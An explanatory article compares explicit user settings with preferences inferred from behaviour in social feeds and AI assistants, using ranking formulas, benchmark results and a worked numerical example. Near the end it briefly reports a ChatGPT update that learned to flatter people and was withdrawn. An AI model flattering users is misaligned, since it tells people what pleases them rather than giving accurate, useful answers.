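# Explicit User Controls versus Inferred Preferences in Deployed AI Systems

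## What are the two ways of fitting a system to its user?

Explicit user controls and inferred preferences are two ways of fitting a system to its user. With an explicit control, the person changes a visible setting, such as a topic filter, a tone setting or a spending limit. With inferred preferences, the system records what the person does and uses that record to infer what they probably want. Social media feeds rely mostly on inference but also offer a few settings. Chat assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) now combine the two as well.

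Neither is obviously better. Inference requires no effort from the user and can pick up distinctions that nobody would put in a menu, but it can go wrong in ways the user never sees. A setting is easy to understand but coarse, and most people never change it. Designers have argued since the 1990s about when a setting serves people better, and the answer depends partly on what happens inside the system after someone changes it.

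### One feed, two routes

Suppose someone opens Instagram every evening and wants to see less about politics. Instagram fills the feed using a recommender, a system that chooses and orders items, here posts, for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommenders, unlike search engines, often work without a query. The user's wish therefore has to reach the recommender some other way.

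One way to fit a system to its user is to provide explicit settings. In January 2025, Instagram and Threads introduced a political content setting with three positions, "less", "standard" and "more", according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. This is a coarse control, meaning a plainly labelled setting with few positions that the user changes directly.

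The other way is to infer the user's preferences from their behaviour, which needs no menu. The user scrolls past political posts without commenting, but watches a video about bread to the end. A learned preference model is a statistical model that uses clicks, ratings, conversations or other behaviour to predict what a user wants. With enough behaviour like this, it ranks political posts lower. The user model is whatever the system stores or infers about this one person. It may be a readable list of topics, but it is often a string of numbers. X, formerly Twitter, describes a ranking model that works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, with no hand-built features.

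The switch requires someone to decide what counts as politics, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" there. The learned model doesn't need that definition because it adjusts to how the user responds to each post, but it can only infer why the user skipped one.

A user who changes no settings gets the default, which the company chooses and can later change. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, limited political recommendations for everyone who did not opt out, and NPR's *Meta is limiting how much political content users see* (2024) explained how to do so. A year later, the "standard" setting included political recommendations again. According to the running log that Stepanov and Gupta (2021) began for Meta in *Political Content in Feeds*, changing Facebook's own default could bring more political content in September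 2024, but by May 2025 people changed it to see less.

The two routes can conflict, as when a user chooses "less" political content and then reads forty political posts in a row on election night. A user's setting that takes precedence over what the system has inferred is called an override. Meta's September 2025 policy, *Our approach to political content*, uses both routes. Meta ranks political posts by direct and indirect signals, as it ranks everything else, and users can adjust how much political content they see. The policy does not specify which takes precedence.

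### The score behind the feed

Which one prevails is a matter of arithmetic. A recommender learns a function that scores each item for a given user in a given context, such as the time of day or the device, and then shows the highest-scoring items in order, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) sets out. In large feeds the score is typically a weighted sum. For user u and item x:

score(u, x) = w₁·f₁(u, x) + w₂·f₂(u, x) + … + wₙ·fₙ(u, x)

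Each f is a signal, usually the predicted probability that u will take a certain action on x, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. Each w is the weight on that action. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the general form.

Real weights are public for one platform, X (formerly Twitter). It released its formula in 2023, the first major social media company to do so, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. On 13 August 2026, X added the weights it was then using to its public code, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. By early December, according to the commentator Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like had a weight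 of 0.708 and a press of "not interested" had −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August.

Suppose the model gives a user a 10 per cent chance of liking a political post and a 0.2 per cent chance of pressing "not interested". On those two terms alone, the post gains 0.071 and loses 0.111, so its score falls below zero. For a second user with the same chance of a like but only a 0.02 per cent chance of pressing "not interested", the post scores about +0.06 and remains a candidate. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probability of each action, not the number of times people have taken it. A popular claim that one report on X cancels 468 likes, reached by dividing 234 by 0.5, makes this mistake. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that people report posts so rarely that the tiny probability needs a huge weight to affect the ranking at all.

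The model infers the f's from behaviour. The platform usually picks the w's, often with A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions, but the weights can also be calculated from data. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out which weights would serve users best, and found that a behaviour deserves more weight the better it indicates what people value and the less noisily a model can predict it. Meta's log records weight changes the company made for everyone, which gave users less political content without their changing any settings. During 2021 Meta began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts and more on predicted negative feedback, and in July 2022 it made the lower weight on comments and shares global.

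A user's control acts on the same formula at one of two places. It can fully override the user model by removing items before they are scored, so that nothing in the model can bring them back. X does this with posts that contain a muted keyword or come from a blocked or muted account.

Or the control can set a weight. Let pol(x) be an estimate, between 0 and 1, that post x is political. The simplest version of a "less politics" setting is then:

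new score(u, x) = score(u, x) − λ·pol(x)

Here λ is zero at "standard", positive at "less" and negative at "more". With λ at 0.5, the score of a plainly political post falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which still ranks above a gardening post at 0.3. Choosing "less" therefore reduces political content, but a political post can still rank high if the user model predicts that the user will like it enough. With a setting of this kind, the user's choice and the model's prediction both affect the ranking.

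Even this crude switch has a learned part, which estimates pol(x). In 2023 Meta was using the comments under a post to help determine whether the post was political. The system has to infer something about posts, but it doesn't have to infer anything about the user. A control's fidelity is how far it changes the system's behaviour in the way its label describes. Here, fidelity depends on λ and on the quality of pol(x), and the user can see neither. The control's effect across a whole platform also depends on its uptake, the share of users who have changed it.

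### From switches to clicks

Real features range from on/off filters that users set themselves to systems that infer preferences from clicks. Meta's *User Control*, the company's list of what people can adjust on its platforms, covers most of that range.

| Feature | What the user does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Flips one switch | Time replaces the personal score |
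| Hidden words, muted accounts | Names a word or an account once | Matching posts drop out |
| Political or sensitive content setting | Picks one of a few positions | A topic's weight changes, or its posts drop out |
| Typed request | Writes what they want more or less of | An extra weighted term can join the sum |
| "Not interested" | Presses a button on one post | One more example for the learned model |
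| Star rating | Grades one item | One more example, with a degree |
| Click, pause, skip | Nothing deliberate | One more example, of uncertain meaning |

The newest switch belongs in or near the first row. In December 2026, Meta began letting teenagers in the United States opt out of Instagram's algorithm, under a settlement with state attorneys general, as Bell reported in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram* (2026).

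Companies have also been adding ways for people to describe their interests. Instagram extended its personalization features to the main feed in June 2026 (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*), and in October Facebook added a chatbot prompt through which users add or remove interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Carroll and colleagues add such a request, r, to the formula through the term w·v(u, x, r), where v estimates how satisfied this user would be with this item given what they asked for. Having a language model judge every item for every request would take far too much computation. So they had one judge 220,000 examples in advance and trained a model that needs less computation to imitate it, which reduced the work to a single computation on the text of each request. The platform would normally set the weight w, though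 Carroll and colleagues note that it could let the user do so.

On X, pressing "Not interested" gives the model evidence for its predictions, though the button looks like a command. The model predicts how likely a user is to press it on a given post. A press raises that probability for similar posts, and the large negative weight on it lowers their ranking. Meta similarly says that hiding a Facebook post will "train our systems". One press carries very little information. The user may be tired of politics, of this politician, or of seeing a tenth clip of the same speech, and the model has to generalize from whatever similarities it has learned. Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in Twitter's formula, since users could improve their feeds by spending a little time pressing the button, but thought more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. Carroll and colleagues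 cite research that found existing buttons and toggles were rarely used and often ineffective.

Some systems let people edit the record itself, which fits none of these rows well. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes recommenders whose users can delete past interactions or deselect concepts in their profile. These edits change the predictions by changing their input, while the weights and the learned model stay the same. This works in users' favour only if the user model is scrutable, meaning that they can read, understand and correct it.

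### The debate of 1997

The best-known early debate between the two approaches took place at two conferences in early 1997 and appeared in print as Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in quick, reversible steps and see the result at once. One of his examples, FilmFinder, plotted 1,500 films as coloured dots by year and popularity. Dragging a slider for running time removed dots within a tenth of a second, and when fewer than 25 remained, their titles appeared. He argued that users who can see what a control does feel in charge of the outcome and can take responsibility for it.

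Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, advocated software agents, programs that track a person's habits and interests and act on them without being asked. She argued that the web was too big and changed too much to lay out on a screen, that its new users could not even program their video recorders, and that people with too much to do delegate. A perfect interface for repairing her car's engine would not make her want to repair it, she said, and someone choosing a film sometimes wants a suggestion instead of "4,000 sliders". But one of her own agents, Kasbah, makes the distinction between agents and explicit control less clear. It haggled over second-hand goods within limits its user set explicitly. A user might tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9 and sell within two months.

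Both made concessions. Shneiderman offered to "concede half a point" by accepting adaptive algorithms beneath the interface, like those that adjust a car engine under the bonnet, as long as the user can still predict what the system will do. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, that users must be able to understand and bypass an agent, and that she had picked problems where an error would do little harm, such as suggesting an uninteresting web page. She attributed part of their remaining disagreement to subject matter, since he worked with professionals and orderly databases while she worked with casual users and the web. In one of her slides, she told designers to make the user model available to the user. Shneiderman was delighted with this advice, and remarked that he did not see this in most work on agents.

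A present-day feed fits Maes's terms better than Shneiderman's. His partial concession covered adaptation that leaves the interface predictable, but a feed adapts the content on the screen itself, so users can't predict what the next swipe will show. Maes wanted users to be able to bypass the agent, and a chronological feed roughly provides that. Her other condition, that errors do little harm, is met when a feed shows a dull post but not when an agent can spend the user's money.

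A user who likes short answers from a chat assistant can say so once in the settings, or the assistant can infer it from months of requests to get to the point. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first an explicit preference, which the system can use without further inference, and the second an implicit one. It notes that explicit preferences are highly informative but typically sparse, which is why developers often infer preferences from behaviour instead.

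## How well can a system infer what a person wants?

Most of the behaviour a system can learn from was never meant as a message to it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) is a test of personalization built from more than a million anonymized interactions with social media posts. About 5 per cent of the signals were explicit, such as likes, follows and comments. Nearly 64 per cent of the events were skips, in which the user scrolled on.

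### From clicks to a ranking

A recommender learns from this record in a loop. Each time it shows a post, it logs the post, who saw it and what that person did next. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the logged actions. The new predictions go into the weighted sum that orders the user's next feed, and the user's reactions to that feed become new training data. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

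A company can easily check predictions like these against the next day's log, which records whether the user lingered. But it can't use the log to check the further assumption, which economists call revealed preference, that lingering is a sign of what the user wants.

Jiang and colleagues had to take this further step to build user profiles for their 2026 test, and their rules give an idea of how much evidence it needs. They drew no conclusion from a single skip, because the user might have disliked the post, been busy or been scrolling fast. For most other events, they had a language model propose up to three possible preferences. Each explicit event that supported a proposal added one point, and each implicit event added half a point. A lasting preference that rested on implicit evidence needed 50 points, which took a hundred events such as watching a video nearly to the end. A passing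 interest needed only three points.

### From chats to a profile

A chat assistant can learn from what users write, but users rarely describe their tastes directly. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that happens to mention what they eat. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a user model from such text. The system can describe the person or learn which answers the person would prefer.

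A description usually takes the form of notes. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a language model to keep them. They cut a user's chat history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and after reading each chunk the model rewrote a single note of about 2,000 tokens:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here Cᵢ is the current chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the old note and Mᵢ is the new one. The model writes each note before the user makes later requests, so it has to be trained to recognize which details tend to matter. One note recorded that the user liked spring walks by a river but avoided grassy areas because of a pollen allergy. Other assistants keep many short notes, search for the ones closest in meaning to each new request, and add those to the model's input.

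It can be hard to predict what a commercial assistant will store. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a set of political opinions. ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated the statements up to ten times. It saved a memory after eight prompts discussing abortion, then saved a one-line statement about diversity programmes at the first attempt. On another account, it saved nothing after eleven prompts in favour of gun rights.

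The second approach uses a reward model, which scores each candidate answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers until the one that people chose tends to score higher than the one they rejected. A personal reward model also receives information about one user, such as a profile or a few examples, and the assistant can then favour the answers that score best for that user. Its accuracy is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

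In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models scored 70 to 75 per cent without any information about the user, because much of what one person wants from an answer is what most people want. A score in that range therefore doesn't show that a system has learned anything about an individual. The remaining gap of more than 20 points reflects individual preferences. Dedicated training can apparently close much of such a gap. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports scores of 93.8 and 94.6 per cent on two other test sets for a model trained to judge personal preferences, and finds that larger models generally do better. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ.

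### Why behaviour leaves preference open

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest evidently loves them, or move it away because the guest would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from this example and models media use by a person with two sets of preferences. The impulsive system 1 reacts only to the item on the screen, while the reflective system 2 looks ahead and decides whether the app is worth opening. The platform in the model aims only to make users better off, but it can observe only how long they stay.

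After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. As long as it does, an item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing but still cost W. The user may stay anyway, because each item has a probability p of tempting system 1 into one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The expected number of items, T, and the user's expected net benefit, S, are:

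E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away and both values are zero.

Suppose each item is worth 1.5 to the user while system 2 is interested (v = 1.5) and nothing after that, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere (W = 1). After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability 0.9 (q = 0.9), and system 1 never keeps the user viewing once that interest ends (p = 0). The user views ten items on average and gains 5. The platform then tries different content, and the average session grows to 14 items. If the new content holds system 2's interest for longer, the user's gain rises to 7. If it instead raises p to 0.8, so that system 1 often keeps the user viewing after system 2 has lost interest, the gain falls to 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell them apart by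 testing the change on more users. If it keeps raising p, the user's gain reaches zero when sessions average 15 items. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey".

Engagement can still be a useful guide. If more tempting content is also more valuable, longer sessions go with happier users, up to a point. But in the model, system 2's wishes count as the person's real ones. That is a judgement about which wishes matter, and the platform couldn't have derived it from session lengths.

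Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner P, which turns those values into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

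P(R) = π

The trouble is that every possible R has a planner that fits. One such planner produces π no matter what the person values.

The user who chose "less" politics and then read forty political posts on election night may value political posts and act rationally. Or they may value nothing and read by reflex, or hate political posts and reliably act against their own preferences. All three explanations predict the same clicks, though the last two sound absurd. Watching the user for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the user would do in every situation.

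Armstrong and Mindermann find that an observer can't identify a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Reversing the sign of both leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The absurd explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex, because it has to specify human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their other results assume a "reasonable" programming language.

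People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what someone is likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The theorem also applies to explicit settings, since choosing "less" is behaviour too. But with a setting, the user and the designer both understand the normative assumption that the user's choice states what they want.

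### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured how far engagement and stated wishes diverge on Twitter. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used it at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

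Overall, users liked the choices of Twitter's algorithm slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. Judged by time spent, the ranking clearly served users better, but their ratings show only a small benefit overall and a worse result for political tweets.

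Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by the answers themselves. They scored each "yes" as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each "no" as −1, and kept the ten best of each person's twenty or so tweets. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People's considered answers can apparently be biased too.

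The gaps in stated preference are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The re-ranking was limited to about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Still, the experiment found a gap where Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for one, in content that people stay for but say they don't want.

### What language models pick up from a history

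A language model can read and reason about what people write, not just count their clicks. *PersonaMem-v2* tested this with 1,000 simulated users who revealed most of their preferences indirectly. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers were reasonable but only one suited the user, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Variants of GPT-5 scored between 40 and 55 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives a lower range, 37 to 48 per cent, for frontier models. Removing irrelevant conversations from the history made no significant difference, so the models' main difficulty seems to have been interpreting the clues rather than finding them.

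The models were more accurate when a user's preferences matched a stereotype of their background. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 48.9 per cent for preferences that matched the stereotype, 41.6 per cent for neutral ones and 33.0 per cent for those that went against it. The models were apparently filling gaps with generalisations about people. Accuracy was lowest, at 17.5 per cent, when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, as when a user pastes in a friend's message.

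Newer models have not solved the problem. On *PersonaMem-v3*, AI agents completed only a limited part of the tasks, and had particular trouble with re-ranking a feed and acting without being asked. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, on data from 42 real people who had logged their days for four to six weeks and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The models had to predict those answers. The best score from the log alone was 55.0 per cent. It rose to 73.2 per cent when the models also received each person's self-description and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers.

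Those figures may understate what is possible, because people are not perfectly consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people report their own values, so no system could be expected to score 100 per cent. The logs also mix real events with about as many synthetic ones, many of which were written to hint at a preference.

*JARVIS-Bench* also contains one of the better arguments for inference. Behavioural logs improved predictions substantially more than participants' self-descriptions did. Someone may be unable to say what their favourite songs have in common, but a record of what they play can capture it without any effort on their part, and the system can keep learning as the record grows.

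Training helps as well. For *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on 18,000 examples. It scored 53.8 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, while GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6 per cent. A version that kept a running note scored 55.2 per cent and used a sixteenth as much text when it answered.

### Preferences in the wrong place

A system can know or correctly infer a preference and still apply it where it does not belong. This is called over-personalization. For example, an assistant may have a note that a user likes music with a strong rhythm. When the user asks for something to fall asleep to, the assistant finds the note because it also concerns music, and recommends fast tracks.

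*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses the sleep example and introduces a test called RPEval. The test pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model has to decide whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. When it should play no part, people judged correctly 86 per cent of the time and the four models between 6 and 38 per cent, even though the prompt told the models to consider relevance. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures support this only in part. GPT-5 scored 12 per cent and the older GPT-4.1 scored 28 per cent, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

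Over-personalization can also spread from one subject to another. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Although nobody had told ChatGPT which party the user supported, its answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for accounts with typically Republican opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for those with typically Democratic opinions. It made little difference whether the opinions were in its memory or in its custom instructions, a box where users state what the assistant should know. The study is small and qualitative, and used GPT-4o, but it suggests that a system can also draw inferences from what users enter in explicit controls.

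Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, examined where models go wrong in using stored preferences. They first asked models only to label each preference as one to apply or suppress. On one test, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99 per cent of the preferences it should suppress. When asked to write a response instead, it used those preferences so freely that its answers scored 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. A smaller model, Ministral-3-8B, correctly labelled 84 per cent of such preferences when labelling was its only task, but 19 per cent when it also had to write an answer.

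To find out why, Jang and colleagues read a score directly from each model at the moment of decision:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

When the models were about to write an answer, this score rose for suitable and unsuitable preferences alike, but the models could still tell the two apart about as well as before. The researchers estimated the average increase on separate data and subtracted it. This single correction raised Ministral-3-8B's correct suppression from 15 to 71 per cent on the test data. Letting the model decide which preferences were suitable in a separate step before answering cut Gemma's leakage from 9.44 to 1.06, but only from 6.77 to 4.93 on a test where the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations.

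### Which errors will better models remove?

It is reasonable to expect many of these errors to become less common as AI improves, so someone could doubt that settings have much of a future. Models now prove famous theorems, and they may well learn to notice that a person prefers short answers. The over-personalization that Jang and colleagues studied looks fixable, since the models already had the relevant knowledge and a simple correction recovered much of it. The results for reward models and *PersonaMem-v2* also suggest that more training and larger models reduce the number of missed clues.

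Errors about people with unusual tastes should shrink too, but unevenly. As a system gathers evidence about a person, it needs to rely less on what similar people like. It doesn't yet have this evidence for new users, so those whose tastes differ most from the average get the worst service until it does.

Other errors persist because behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to correct them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform could predict every session perfectly and still be unable to determine whether longer sessions were good for the user. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already predicts behaviour perfectly, so more data of the same kind and more computing power wouldn't help. A different kind of evidence would. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of additional data could help a platform tell its content apart, and in the Twitter experiment a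 single survey question per tweet was enough to produce a noticeably different feed. Deliberate feedback can also mislead a system. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had learned to flatter people, partly from their thumbs-up ratings.

The best defence of inference is that a language model isn't limited to one person's behaviour. It has learned from a large amount of writing in which people regret their late-night scrolling, so it could guess that a user still watching clips at three in the morning would rather stop. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model may have learned the normative assumptions that people share. How well this works is an open question, though it probably works best for common regrets. But the model is still guessing what one person wants from what people in general want, and some people are happy to be awake at three. In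 *PersonaMem-v2*, this kind of guess served atypical users worst.

A system cannot observe a decision that has not yet affected what someone does. If a person who has read many political posts decides today to read fewer, the system has no evidence of that decision until they state it or start to act on it.

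## When could a rough setting beat a good guess?

A setting is imprecise from the start and never improves. Inference often starts out worse and improves with evidence, but it can't remove an error that the evidence contains. The setting therefore serves a person better when its imprecision is smaller than that error.

### An invented example

Suppose an app can show any amount of political content from 0 to 100, and people's ideal amounts are spread evenly across this range. The measure of failure is the squared error, which is the gap between what someone gets and what they want, multiplied by itself. One large miss therefore counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same gap.

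A three-position switch divides a 0–100 range into thirds and gives each user the midpoint of the third they choose: 16.7, 50 or 83.3. If preferences are spread evenly within each third, the mean squared error from this rounding is w²/12, where w is the width of the third, or 33.3²/12 ≈ 93. People also misjudge what they want, and if they are typically wrong by 15 points, simply adding 15² = 225 brings the total to about 318.

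That sum overstates the switch's error, because many misjudgements don't change which position people pick. Someone who wants 10 but thinks they want 20, for example, still picks the lowest position. If the misjudgements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a direct calculation gives about 239. A smooth slider would only reduce this to about 189, because people setting it would still misjudge what they want.

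Now suppose that each observation of a user's behaviour indicates their ideal amount with a random error of about 40 points, plus a constant bias of b points. The bias might come from content that people watch for longer than they would like. Averaging n observations reduces the random part and leaves the bias as it was:

error = 1600/n + b²

| Bias of the inference | Error with unlimited data | Beats a switch error of 318 | Beats a switch error of 239 |
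|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | From 6 observations | From 7 observations |
| 10 | 100 | From 8 observations | From 12 observations |
| 20 | 400 | Never | Never |

Without bias, inference overtakes the switch almost at once, since a feed can collect six observations in a minute. A better method, which starts from the average user and adjusts as evidence arrives, would overtake the switch at the fourth observation. With a bias of 20 points, even a million observations aren't enough. Given enough observations, inference wins if its bias is below about 18 points (the square root of 318), which is a little more than the 15 points by which users misjudge themselves. The result therefore depends mostly on how wrong the system is about a person compared with how wrong that person is about themselves.

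### Best for one person or best on average?

So far the example covers only people who set the switch. Anyone who leaves it alone stays at the midpoint, where the mean squared error is 100²/12 ≈ 833. If 5 per cent of users set it, the average across everyone is

0.05 × 318 + 0.95 × 833 ≈ 808

With ample data and a bias of 20, inference gives a squared error of 400 without any action from users. To match that on its own, the switch would need an uptake of about 84 per cent, or 73 per cent using the more favourable figure of 239. Real uptake is usually far lower. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop at which most platforms put uptake at no more than a few per cent of their users, excluding follow buttons.

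The switch therefore gives a lower error than inference for each person who sets it, but a much higher average error across all users. A company forced to choose would have good reason to pick inference, but it can offer both, with an inferred default and the switch as an override. In the example, this gives an average error of 0.05 × 318 + 0.95 × 400 ≈ 396. The average improves by only 1 per cent, which an A/B test might well miss, but the error for those who use the switch falls by a fifth.

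This calculation assumes that inference is off by the same 20 points for everyone. A shared error is also the easiest kind to fix without a switch, because the company can ask a random sample of users what they want and correct the estimate for everyone. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual items. Predicting a particular person's answers is harder. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

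Suppose instead that inference is perfect for nine users in ten and misses the tenth by 63 points. The average error is again about 400. If half of the badly served users find the switch, uptake is again 5 per cent, but the average error falls to about 214. The same uptake can therefore remove almost none of the error or nearly half of it, depending on who the 5 per cent are. Badly served users have the most reason to look for a setting, though they may not know it exists.

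A platform could also treat the setting as one more piece of evidence and average it with the inferred value. With a bias of 20, an even mix has an error of (318 + 400)/4 ≈ 180, better than either alone, because the two errors are unrelated and partly cancel. For the user whom inference misses by 63 points, however, the same mix gives about 1,070, while a full override gives 318. The mix beats a full override when the bias is below about 31 points, but the platform doesn't know how biased its estimate for a particular user is. A full override gives up some accuracy in ordinary cases to protect the users whom inference misjudges most. A user whom inference was serving perfectly would be worse off after using the switch, but that risk seems acceptable if people can see the effect and undo it.

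### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example leaves out the effort of using a setting. Someone has to find it, understand it and decide what to choose, and Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta research in which young users called it "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings". A small gain in accuracy may not be worth that effort. Asking people directly also takes up their attention.

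It also treats preferences as fixed. Suppose someone's ideal amount moves from 20 to 80 after 20 observations. After 20 more, a plain average has only reached 50. A model that gives recent behaviour more weight adapts faster, but its estimates are noisier because they rely on fewer observations. The switch adapts as soon as the user changes it, but if the user forgets to change it, it stays at 16.7 indefinitely, while inference eventually catches up.

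A different problem is that the best setting can change with context. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. In the evening, the same person may want hours of that singer. If the ideal settings for the two occasions are 20 and 80, a single estimate settles at 50 and is wrong by 30 points both times, however much data it uses. A system that uses the time of day could learn both values, but it would still apply the work setting on a free afternoon.

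Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call such a circumstance a hidden state. They argue that letting users choose among several algorithms is more reliable than predicting their state. But the listener then has to choose again each time the state changes.

Finally, a user who sets a switch knows why the feed changed. The commercial value of that knowledge is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence that transparency or explanations affect whether people keep using a platform, although one company reported a benefit from notes such as "person X also clicked Y". But continued use is a poor measure of whether an explanation serves its purpose, which is to let users correct the cause of a bad recommendation without having to experiment.

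### Users who train the algorithm

Many people do experiment. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, and nearly 60 per cent said they acted deliberately to shape their future feed. One person pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content for a while. About 30 per cent said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that kept no record. In another survey of 100 people, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to shape what others see.

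These users act on their own ideas of how the algorithm works, which researchers call folk theories (reviewed in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, 2025). In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether changing users' theories changes their behaviour. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told one group that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told another that it learned mainly from listening time, and gave a third no details. The algorithm was the same for everyone. The first group gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, and the second gave 6.4.

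Even if participants were trying to please the experimenters, that can't easily explain the whole result. The listening-time group gave fewer ratings than the group without details, although the researchers had not mentioned ratings to either. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, and moved through the songs faster. When asked about the apps they use, about 47 per cent of participants described similar tactics. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its counts varied widely between runs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they love the band and wanted more punk.

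The listener used that thumbs-up to tell the algorithm something, guessing how it would be interpreted, so the rating doesn't measure how much they enjoyed the song. Stray and colleagues describe the general problem, often called Goodhart's law, that a measure changes its meaning once people know that decisions depend on it. In the invented example, the listener's guess about the algorithm could reduce the bias if correct and increase it if wrong.

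In the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, users' strategic behaviour can either help or mislead a platform. When the platform and its users want similar enough things, strategic behaviour improves the platform's results because it supplies cues that the platform would otherwise miss. But people adapt to one particular algorithm, so their data can badly mislead the platform about how they would respond to another, even a slightly different one. Cen and colleagues recommend offering a choice of algorithms. They also recommend feedback that takes little effort and that the platform uses well, so that people have less to gain from behaving strategically.

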